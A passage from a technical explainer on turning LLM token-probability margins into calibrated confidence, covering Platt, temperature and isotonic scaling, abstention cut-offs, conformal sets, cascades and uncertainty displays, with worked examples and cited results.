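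$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.25m - 0.5)}}$$

| Margin (nats) | Logistic of the raw margin | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 44% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 62% |
| 6.39 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88% |

The margin of 1.10 nats now gives a 44% probability of being right, and an answer needs a margin of 6.39 nats to reach 75%. Each extra nat multiplies the odds of being right by 1.28, compared with 2.72 for the raw logistic. A tie between the top two options gives 38%, which is plausible because the right answer may be neither of them.

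### Platt scaling

The invented map is an example of Platt scaling. The input is a set of answers, each with a margin and a mark of right or wrong. Software then finds the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ for which

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(am+b)}}$$

fits the marks best. Each right answer costs $-\log q$ and each wrong one costs $-\log(1-q)$, and the best fit has the lowest total cost. A wrong answer with a margin of 10 nats costs 10.0 under the raw logistic but only 2.1 under the invented map, so a few confident mistakes can pull the slope well below 1. The output is a formula that converts any new margin into a probability.

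According to *Classifier Calibration*, John Platt designed the method for the margins of support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Those margins are distances from a boundary, but like token margins, they can exceed 1. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) reports that standard Platt scaling works poorly on token probabilities because they cluster near 1, and that replacing $p$ with $\log(1/(1-p))$ largely solves the problem. This turns 0.99 and 0.999 into 4.6 and 6.9. A margin in nats is already spread out in much the same way.

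*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) also fits Platt scaling to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, instead of probabilities, so a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave an already calibrated score unchanged.

scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the user guide of a popular machine-learning library, notes that Platt scaling works best when the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same variance. In that case the best slope and intercept have simple formulas:

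$$a = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_W}{s^2}, \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \frac{\mu_R^2 - \mu_W^2}{2s^2}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ are the average margins of right and wrong answers, $s$ is their shared standard deviation and $\pi$ is the accuracy. Averages of 6 and 2 nats, a standard deviation of 4 and an accuracy of 62% give the invented map's slope of 0.25 and intercept of −0.5. Real margins can't follow this pattern exactly, because the top token's margin is never below zero. The formulas still show that the slope depends on how far apart the margins of right and wrong answers are, while accuracy affects only the intercept.

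The method's main weakness is the fixed shape of its curve. If learned misconceptions keep accuracy at 85% however wide the margin gets, a Platt map with a positive slope will be overconfident at wide margins, because it always approaches 100%. Fitting separate maps for different kinds of question can help if the relation between margin and accuracy differs among them. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) does this for clusters of similar samples, but notes that a single map, with only two parameters, is less prone to overfitting.

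The developer should exclude margins known only as lower bounds from the fit, and can measure the accuracy of those answers as a separate group. Once the map is fitted, a lower bound on the margin gives a lower bound on the probability of being right. With the invented map, a margin of at least 5.78 nats gives a probability of at least 72%.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs the logits or log-probabilities of all the permitted options, along with the right answer to each question. It divides every logit by a single positive number $T$ and applies softmax again, with $T$ chosen to minimize the average negative log-probability of the right options. This gives every option a new probability, and the highest one is the confidence. In the planet question, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence in Mercury from 0.80 to 0.59.

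This temperature is applied after the model has answered, so unlike the temperature setting for generating text, it doesn't change the answers. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to a calibration test that Cox proposed in 1958. They also show that log-probabilities give exactly the same result as logits, so the method still works when an interface returns only log-probabilities.

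With only two candidates, temperature scaling gives the logistic function of $m/T$. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) points out that this is Platt scaling with no intercept. A margin of zero therefore always gives 50%, so temperature scaling can't reproduce the invented map's 38%. With $K$ candidates, the top probability never falls below $1/K$, even on trick questions where the model does worse than guessing.

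Temperature scaling can also fail when the model makes no mistakes on the labeled questions. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best temperature if the set contains at least one error. With no errors, the fit keeps improving as $T$ approaches zero, where every answer gets a confidence of 100%. A small sample can easily contain no errors by chance. They suggest either not allowing $T$ below 1, so that fitting can't raise confidence, or adding a little smoothing.

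### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression takes the same input as Platt scaling, a score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, but doesn't assume a particular curve. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the answers from lowest to highest score and assigns 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. Whenever a value is higher than the next, it replaces both with their average, and continues merging neighboring groups until the values no longer decrease.

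Applied to the ten invented answers with the spread score in the first section, this gives:

| Scores | Marks | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43, 0.52 | wrong, wrong | 0 |
| 0.58, 0.63 | right, wrong | 0.50 |
| 0.71, 0.76, 0.87 | right, right, wrong | 0.67 |
| 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | right, right, right | 1 |

The steps can follow almost any reliability curve, including one that levels off at 85%. But the map in this example overfits, since it assigns certainty from only two or three answers. Its calibration error on these ten answers is zero by construction, so the developer has to measure the error on other answers. The developer can do this by splitting the data into ten parts and converting the scores in each part with a map fitted on the other nine, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* does for Platt scaling.

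The map reduces ten different scores to four values, so 0.71 and 0.87 now receive the same probability. According to the scikit-learn documentation, such ties can change ranking measures like AUROC, and isotonic regression is preferable to Platt scaling only with more than about 1,000 samples.

### What a map cannot repair

Platt scaling with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. None of the three methods adds information about which answers are right.

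A map therefore can't make a saturated signal informative. If right and wrong answers both have margins around 20 nats, the averages $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ are nearly equal and the fitted slope is close to zero, so every answer gets roughly the model's average accuracy as its confidence. A map also can't separate answers that have identical scores. A score with four values still offers only four thresholds after calibration (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026, *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*).

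ECE can be low even when the converted probabilities are little better than assigning every item the overall accuracy. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) found this with token probabilities used to locate errors in code. Platt scaling lowered ECE, but mainly because the converted probabilities were all close to the overall accuracy. The Brier skill score, which measures improvement over that baseline, stayed low.

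### Before and after fitting on math problems

Ma and colleagues tested calibration maps on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models solved math word problems, writing out their reasoning before giving a final number. The test sets had 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 400 from the harder GSMHard and 300 from SVAMP. Each dataset had another 700 to 7,473 problems available for fitting the maps.

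They scored each response by token probability, averaged over either the answer tokens or the whole response. This table gives the ECE of both scores before fitting, and of the answer-only score after two kinds of fitting:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Whole response | Answer only | Answer only, temperature | Answer only, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
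| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.175 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
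| DeepSeek-R1-8B, SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.164 | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
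| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.032 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.035 |

Before fitting, the answer-only ECE is close to the error rate in every row, as expected when confidence saturates. If every answer has a confidence near 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the share of wrong answers.

The whole-response average had a lower ECE than the answer-token score in all 15 rows. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences in probability that accumulate over the reasoning. They found that the average tends to rise during responses that end correctly and fall during the others. But some of the advantage may be coincidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, average confidence on GSM8K must have been between 0.77 and 0.88, which happens to match its accuracy there. On GSMHard, its accuracy was 47 points lower, but its average confidence was still about 0.81, assuming the model was overconfident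 throughout. After isotonic regression, the two scores were about equally good, with the whole-response average better in eight rows, the answer-token score better in six, and one tie.

Isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on the answer-only average in all 15 rows. Guo and colleagues found the opposite for most image classifiers. For one network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. One likely reason for the difference is that temperature scaling has no intercept. When Ma and colleagues fitted Platt scaling with an intercept to P(True), it had the lower ECE in eight rows and isotonic regression did in six. The missing intercept may therefore matter more than the rigid shape of the curve.

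After temperature scaling, the confidence scores contained little information about which individual answers were right. Llama-3.1-8B's Brier scores were 0.134 on GSM8K and 0.219 on GSMHard, compared with 0.145 and 0.228 for a baseline that gives every answer the model's average accuracy on that dataset. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's Brier scores were 0.059 and 0.210, compared with 0.058 and 0.210 for the baseline. The large drops in ECE came mostly from learning how accurate the model was overall.

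The fitted slopes for P(True) show the same effect. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.315 to 0.016 with a slope of only 0.054. At that slope, widening the margin between "True" and "False" from 0 to 10 nats would raise the fitted probability only from 61% to 73%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, the slope was −0.30, so the map reversed the ranking but still improved ECE. Afrin and Shihab avoid reversals by requiring a nonnegative slope.

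Ma and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same response through the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. Without a calibration map, it had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, including 0.152 for Llama-3.1-8B. But they chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 labeled examples, so the comparison with untuned scores isn't quite fair.

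None of the answer scores in this study was a margin. The same procedures work on margins, but the fitted temperatures and ECE values don't carry over. P(True) is the closest to a margin, because its log-odds are the margin between "True" and "False". The warning about saturation probably applies to margins read after long reasoning, but may not apply to those for option letters that a model writes immediately.

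### How many labeled answers

For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labeled examples were enough to reduce the answer-only ECE substantially on all three datasets. Scikit-learn's figure of 1,000 is much higher because it suits a different goal. Fifty labels are enough to estimate an accuracy of 35% to within about 13 points either way, which is precise enough to correct a confidence near 100%. Learning how accuracy varies with the score takes far more labels, because each part of the score's range needs its own.

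GSMHard needed fewer examples than the easier datasets. Ma and colleagues explain that errors expose overconfidence, and a random sample contains more errors when the problems are hard. If accuracy matched the test results, 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B would include about 32 errors on GSMHard but 9 on GSM8K. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, a sample of 50 has a 24% chance of containing no errors, in which case temperature scaling fails.

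One suggestion for when labels are scarce is to oversample the model's errors. This would need a correction, since a map fitted to a set with too many errors would be underconfident. For margins, it seems sensible to start by fitting a Platt map with an intercept to a few hundred randomly chosen answers. Isotonic regression becomes an option with 1,000 or more.

### Moving a map to another task or model

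All three methods assume that the labeled answers resemble the ones the system will meet later. Ma and colleagues broke this assumption on purpose by fitting maps to the answer-only average in one setting and applying them unchanged in another. "Llama" here is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE with no map | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
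| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

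Maps from the easier dataset helped somewhat on the harder one, but maps from the harder dataset usually did harm on the easier one because they lowered confidence too much. The worst result, 0.824, equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, so nearly every answer must have received a confidence close to zero. Qwen's temperature on GSM8K was 3.90 and Llama's was 1.82, so applying Qwen's temperature to Llama probably spread the probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens. Restricting the calculation to a short list of permitted answers would prevent this failure.

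Even for one model, the same margin can correspond to different probabilities of being right on different tasks. The Platt maps for P(True) in Llama-3.1-8B had similar slopes, 0.53 on GSM8K and 0.57 on GSMHard, but intercepts of 0.48 and −1.74. A margin of 3 nats in favor of "True" therefore corresponded to an 89% chance of being right on GSM8K and 49% on GSMHard. The intercepts differ by 2.22, close to the 2.16 difference in the log-odds of the model's accuracy on the two datasets. This suggests keeping the slope for a new task and adjusting only the intercept, which would require just an estimate of the model's accuracy there. This wouldn't always work, because for Qwen3-8B-Thinking the intercepts differed by 2.9 and the log-odds of accuracy by only 1.7.

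*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also describes a fitted temperature as specific to its dataset. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that calibration maps transfer best between datasets with similar gaps between average confidence and accuracy. A map fitted on another dataset sometimes beat one fitted on the target dataset, when the target data showed too little overconfidence for a reliable fit.

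A map from margins to probabilities can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another, even if accuracy is the same on both. Suppose a map assigns 0% to half of the answers and 100% to the other half. On the first task, every answer assigned 100% is right and every answer assigned 0% is wrong. On the second, half of the answers in each group are right. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 0.5 on the second. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task without labels from that task or further assumptions.

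They also ran 1,176 transfers between eight tasks, with 13 models judging whether answers were correct. The judges stated their confidence as a number, so the scores were not token probabilities. The difference in accuracy between two tasks only weakly predicted how badly a map would transfer (correlation 0.25, with an interval that included zero). Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a Platt map fitted on the old task. A developer who moves a margin-based self-report to a new task or model should therefore label at least a small sample there and refit the map.

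## Choosing the cut-off

A calibration map gives each answer a probability of being right, but the developer still has to decide how high that probability must be before the system answers. The decision depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with how useful a right one is.

### The cost rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero when

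$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

At that threshold the odds of being right are $c$ to 1, so the log-odds are $\log c$. A Platt map with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ gives log-odds of $am + b$, so the cut-off on the margin is

$$m^* = \frac{\log c - b}{a}$$

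The invented map in the previous section had a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.5. The table compares its cut-offs with the cut-offs you get by treating the logistic of the raw margin as the chance of being right.

| Cost of a mistake | Required probability | Cut-off from the map (nats) | Cut-off from the raw margin (nats) | Real chance of being right at the raw cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
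| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 0 | 38% |
| 3 | 75% | 6.39 | 1.10 | 44% |
| 9 | 90% | 10.79 | 2.20 | 51% |

When the penalty for a mistake is 3 points, an answer with a margin of 1.10 nats loses about 1.2 points on average, but it would still pass a cut-off based on the raw margin.

If abstaining earns $g$ points instead of zero, the threshold becomes $(c+g)/(1+c)$. For example, if sending a question to a person loses 0.4 points, $g$ is −0.4, and with $c = 3$ the threshold falls to 65%.

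### Fixed numbers and percentiles

Many developers can't put a number on $c$, and some pick a cut-off without one. In an example in Together AI's *Log probabilities*, a small model sorts emails into four categories, and the software can send an email to a larger model if the first token's probability is below 0.85. The page doesn't explain the choice of 0.85. According to the page, a typical clear email scores about 0.99 and ambiguous ones often score between 0.5 and 0.7, so any cut-off between 0.7 and 0.99 would separate those two groups. If the probabilities were calibrated, 0.85 would suit a task where a mistake loses 5.7 times as much as a right answer gains. With only two candidates, a probability of 0.85 corresponds to a margin of 1.73 nats, which the invented map converts to a 48% chance of being right.

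*InflectionLM*, a demonstration program, prints tokens in red when their probability is below 0.6, also without explaining the number. The choice matters less there, because the color only marks places where the text could easily have continued differently. The cut-off of 0.9 in MARS did come from experiments, but they measured speed and output quality rather than confidence.

A percentile cut-off depends on how many answers people can check. If a team can check 200 of the 1,000 answers that arrive each day, it checks the 200 with the narrowest margins. This requires no labels and no map, and it still works if every margin is rescaled. Farr and colleagues found about half of one model's labeling errors by checking the least certain 20% of its labels.

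However, a percentile cut-off fixes the workload without limiting the number of errors the team misses. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the daily number of errors rises from 100 to 300, but the team still checks only 200 answers. If it still finds half of the errors, the number it misses rises from 50 to 150.

### A target error rate

A developer can instead decide what error rate is tolerable and accept as many answers as possible within it. This means computing the risk-coverage curve on labeled answers. In this invented example, each row shows the result of accepting every answer with at least that margin:

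| Margin (nats) | Right or wrong | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 | right | 0 of 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 12.8 | right | 0 of 2 | 0% | 17% |
| 11.5 | right | 0 of 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 9.9 | right | 0 of 4 | 0% | 33% |
| 8.7 | wrong | 1 of 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 7.4 | right | 1 of 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 6.8 | right | 1 of 7 | 14% | 58% |
| 5.1 | right | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 67% |
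| 4.0 | right | 1 of 9 | 11% | 75% |
| 2.9 | wrong | 2 of 10 | 20% | 83% |
| 1.6 | right | 2 of 11 | 18% | 92% |
| 0.4 | wrong | 3 of 12 | 25% | 100% |

For a target error rate of 15%, the lowest acceptable cut-off is 4.0 nats, which gives 75% coverage. A program that worked down the table and stopped as soon as the error rate passed 15% would choose 9.9 nats and answer only a third of the questions.

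Nine accepted answers are too few to rely on. If the true error rate were 43%, there would still be a 5% chance of at most one error in nine answers, so the data can't rule out an error rate nearly three times the target.

### How many labeled answers a cut-off needs

Suppose a developer fixes a cut-off, labels $n$ of the answers it accepts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be $0.95^n$. That falls below 5% when

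$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} = 58.4$$

A developer needs 59 accepted answers without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With one error, the developer needs 93 accepted answers, and with two errors, 124. To conclude with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 accepted answers without an error.

These numbers count only accepted answers. If the cut-off accepts 30% of answers, the developer has to collect about 200 to get 59 accepted ones. A system with a true error rate of 1% can also fail the test by bad luck, because its chance of making no errors in 59 accepted answers is only 55%.

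The calculation assumes that the developer chose the cut-off before seeing the labels. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one favors cut-offs that did well in the sample by chance. The simplest fix is to choose the cut-off on one set of labeled answers and test it once on another.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a single set but made the test stricter. For each of 101 possible cut-offs on a model's stated confidence, they computed an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, with a failure probability of 0.05/101 instead of 0.05. They then took the most permissive cut-off whose bound was within the target. Under this rule, a target of 5% would require at least 149 accepted answers, even if none were wrong.

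They tried the method with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, using a fifth of its 14,267 questions to choose the cut-offs and the rest to check them. In one prompt, they told the model only that it would gain 1 point for a right answer and lose 1 for a wrong one. Their full prompt also offered 0.4 points for abstaining and listed principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence.

| Target error rate | Cut-off, short prompt | Actual error rate | Cut-off, full prompt | Actual error rate |
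|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | none | – |
| 20% | 0.92 | 13% | 0.94 | 14% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 24% | 0.74 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.52 | 34% | 0.26 | 34% |

The method was cautious, with actual error rates 6 to 7 percentage points below the targets. At a target error rate of 20%, it accepted only 20% of answers with the short prompt and 16% with the full one. At a target of 10%, it found no acceptable cut-off, which Zong and colleagues attribute to the strict correction and the small share of data used to choose the cut-off. The same procedure would also work on margins.

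### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of just one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer. Applied to option letters, it also produces a cut-off on the margin.

Suppose a developer has 99 labeled questions and wants a 90% guarantee. For each question, software computes how far the right option's log-probability is below the top option's, which is zero when the model is right. The cut-off is the 90th smallest of these 99 gaps, say 4.2 nats. For a new question, the set contains every option within 4.2 nats of the top one. If the margin is above 4.2 nats, the set contains only the top option, which the system can give as the answer. Otherwise, the system abstains or shows a person the options in the set.

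The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the labeled ones, meaning that any order of the 100 questions is equally likely. The new question's gap is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, apart from ties, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. The argument doesn't require calibrated probabilities or a particular curve, but it fails if new questions come from a different source or if users learn to ask harder ones.

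The guarantee also applies to the average over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose the system answers only the 400 of 1,000 questions whose sets contain one option, and 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right answer. If all the misses are among those 400, a quarter of the system's answers are wrong. Zong and colleagues' method directly bounds the error rate among accepted answers, which is usually what a self-report needs. It assumes that labeled and future answers are independent draws from the same distribution, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

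Saturation leaves conformal sets valid but makes them useless. If the model is wrong on more than a tenth of questions, and puts the right option 20 nats below the top one whenever it is wrong, the cut-off will be about 20 nats and most sets will contain several options.

### Deferring to a larger model

In a cascade, a small model answers each question first, and the system can then defer the question to a larger model. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule, which is to defer whenever the small model's confidence score is below a cut-off. If the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 10 and the system defers 20% of questions, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units. A budget of 3 units per question therefore sets the cut-off at the 20th percentile of the scores.

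For a single label, the standard score is the probability of the predicted class, a rule that dates to Chow in 1970. Gupta and colleagues studied longer outputs with FLAN-T5, a family of small models. Summing the tokens' log-probabilities deferred long outputs regardless of quality, while averaging them overcorrected and deferred short ones. They then tried quantiles, such as the log-probability that 40% of the tokens fall below. Quantiles could beat both the sum and the average, but no single quantile worked on every dataset. A rule trained on several quantiles gave the most consistent results. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared six fixed rules on a mixture of tasks and found the 40% quantile a reasonable alternative to its default rule.

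Together AI's example is a current version of the same idea, with Qwen3.5-9B as the small model. It avoids the length problem by asking for only a category name.

Confidence in the small model's answer is only half of what a good deferral rule needs, because deferring helps only if the large model does better. Let $q$ be the large model's chance of being right and $k$ the price of using it, in the same points as before. Deferring is worthwhile when

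$$(1+c)(q-p) > k$$

With $c = 3$, $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, the system should defer when $p$ is below 0.85. So a cut-off of 0.85 is reasonable under some assumptions, if $p$ is calibrated. But an email that is hard for the small model may also be hard for the large one. If $q$ is only 0.6 for such emails, the cut-off should drop to 0.55.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The model can also apply the cut-off itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks reward it. They propose that each question's instructions state a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This reverses the cost rule by deriving the penalty from the cut-off. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3. A model that follows these instructions correctly at every target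 would have what they call behavioral calibration. They report no experiment testing the proposal.

The same four researchers tested it in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA to four models and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to stating a penalty. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores when a mistake costs 1 point:

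| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the consistency check averaged below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. A negative average at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although the prompt set a 75% confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence.

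Zong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their full prompt includes the payoffs, the principles and a request for a stated confidence. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess, which shows whether the withheld answers were mostly wrong. With payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. If every answer had met the threshold, the expected error rate would have been at most 30%.

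GPT-5 mini also responded weakly to large changes in the payoffs. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 points moved the threshold from 70% to 99.4%, but the error rate among given answers stayed at about 42%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still answered 68% of the questions on which its answer or best guess was right.

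Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in how well abstentions targeted wrong answers, compared with a cut-off on stated confidence at the same coverage. The improvement was 78% for Llama-3-8B and 16% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but GPT-5 mini did 8% worse. Llama was the only one of the three models for which they could test a cut-off on token probabilities, using the geometric mean over the answer. At 45% coverage, Llama's error rate was 60.5% with that cut-off, 57.1% with a cut-off on stated confidence and 51.5% with the full prompt.

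On one small model, instructions worked better than an average of token probabilities, but the comparison did not include a margin. A stated threshold is also one of the few options for models that return no log-probabilities. However, the threshold in the prompt predicts the resulting error rate poorly, so a developer has to measure that rate on labeled answers, as with any other cut-off.

### When the right cut-off changes

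Harder questions need a higher cut-off. With $c = 3$, the maps that Ma and colleagues fitted to P(True) for Llama-3.1-8B give a cut-off of 1.2 nats on GSM8K and 5.0 nats on GSMHard. If a developer kept the 1.2-nat cut-off for GSMHard, answers just above it would be right about 25% of the time instead of 75%.

A model update can change the scale of the margins even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose an update doubles every margin. The invented map's slope then halves, and the cut-off for $c = 3$ should rise from 6.39 to 12.79 nats. With the old cut-off, the system would start accepting answers that had a margin of 3.2 nats before the update and are right only 57% of the time. Real updates are unlikely to be so uniform, but further post-training can widen margins considerably, as it did in the Tülu models. A percentile cut-off recomputed after the update would handle a pure change of scale,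 because the answers keep the same ranking.

Changing the prompt can have as large an effect. In Zong and colleagues' results, the confidence cut-off for a 40% error rate was 0.52 with the short prompt and 0.26 with the full one, for the same model and questions. Kim and Kang found that the prompt also changes token scores, including their ranking, and adjusting the cut-off cannot fix a worse ranking.

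Developers can watch for some of these changes without labels. If 20% of margins normally fall below the cut-off and the share rises to 35%, either the questions or the scale has changed. A model that becomes confidently wrong about a new topic would not trigger this warning, because its margins stay wide. To find such mistakes, developers need to label a random sample of accepted answers from time to time, and always after changing the model or prompt.

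## Showing the margin to people

A display of a model's uncertainty can suggest which parts of its answer a reader should check. Most of the displays below use the probability of each written token. Some also list the runner-up, which is enough to calculate the margin, but none shows the margin directly.

### Forms of display

The most common display colors every token by its probability. Huang (2024), in *Evaluate and filter LLM output using logprobs & colored text*, gives code for a simple version. In one example, a model told to "Say dog or cat" wrote "Dog" with a log-probability of −0.326. Raising *e* to that power gives a probability of 72.18%, which the program shows in the sixth of its eight colors. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, uses dark green for probabilities of 0.8 and up, light green from 0.6, yellow from 0.4, orange from 0.2, and a fifth color below 0.2. *LogitScope*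 (2026) can color by entropy instead, and *LLMbench* (2026) shrinks each token to a colored cell so that a reader can compare two models' responses at a glance.

Other displays mark only the tokens below a cut-off. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighted tokens in red if their log-probability was below −1 (a probability of 0.37) and in pink if it was between −1 and −0.5 (0.37 to 0.61). They chose these values to mark uncertain text without overwhelming the reader.

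Words often consist of several tokens, so a display needs a rule for combining them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) calculate a word's uncertainty as 1 minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For a word whose tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99, the uncertainty is about 0.34. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) gives a word the highest uncertainty of any of its tokens, which would be 0.70 here. The higher figure is usually more useful because averaging hides the uncertain token, as it did with "Kuala Lumpur".

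A display can also list the alternatives when the reader points at or clicks on a token. In *TokenScope* (2026), selecting an alternative makes the model continue from there, so the reader can see whether the runner-up leads to a different answer. *HiLDe* (2025), a code editor extension, ranks the alternatives, explains how each would change the program and lets the programmer swap one in. However, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that interfaces return log-probabilities only along the sequence the model wrote. If an alternative name is three tokens long, the list contains only its first token.

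The simplest display gives one number or band for the whole answer. Villavicencio and colleagues drew it as a bar that fills with red as uncertainty rises. They based the bar on the model's stated confidence, but it could instead use the margin at an option letter, converted by a calibration map.

### From log-probabilities to colors

Suppose a model writes the caption "Workers completed the Eiffel Tower in 1887." The date is wrong, because work began in 1887 and ended in 1889. In this table the probabilities are invented, the colors follow the tiers in LLM-FACETS, and the marks follow the cut-offs that Bo and colleagues used:

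| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Color | Mark | Runner-up | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | −0.478 | 0.62 | light green | none | Engineers (0.21) | 1.08 |
| completed | −1.079 | 0.34 | orange | red | finished (0.32) | 0.06 |
| the | −0.051 | 0.95 | dark green | none | work (0.02) | 3.86 |
| Eiffel | −0.010 | 0.99 | dark green | none | tower (0.005) | 5.29 |
| Tower | −0.001 | 0.999 | dark green | none | tower (0.0005) | 7.60 |
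| in | −0.073 | 0.93 | dark green | none | on (0.04) | 3.15 |
| 188 | −0.020 | 0.98 | dark green | none | March (0.01) | 4.58 |
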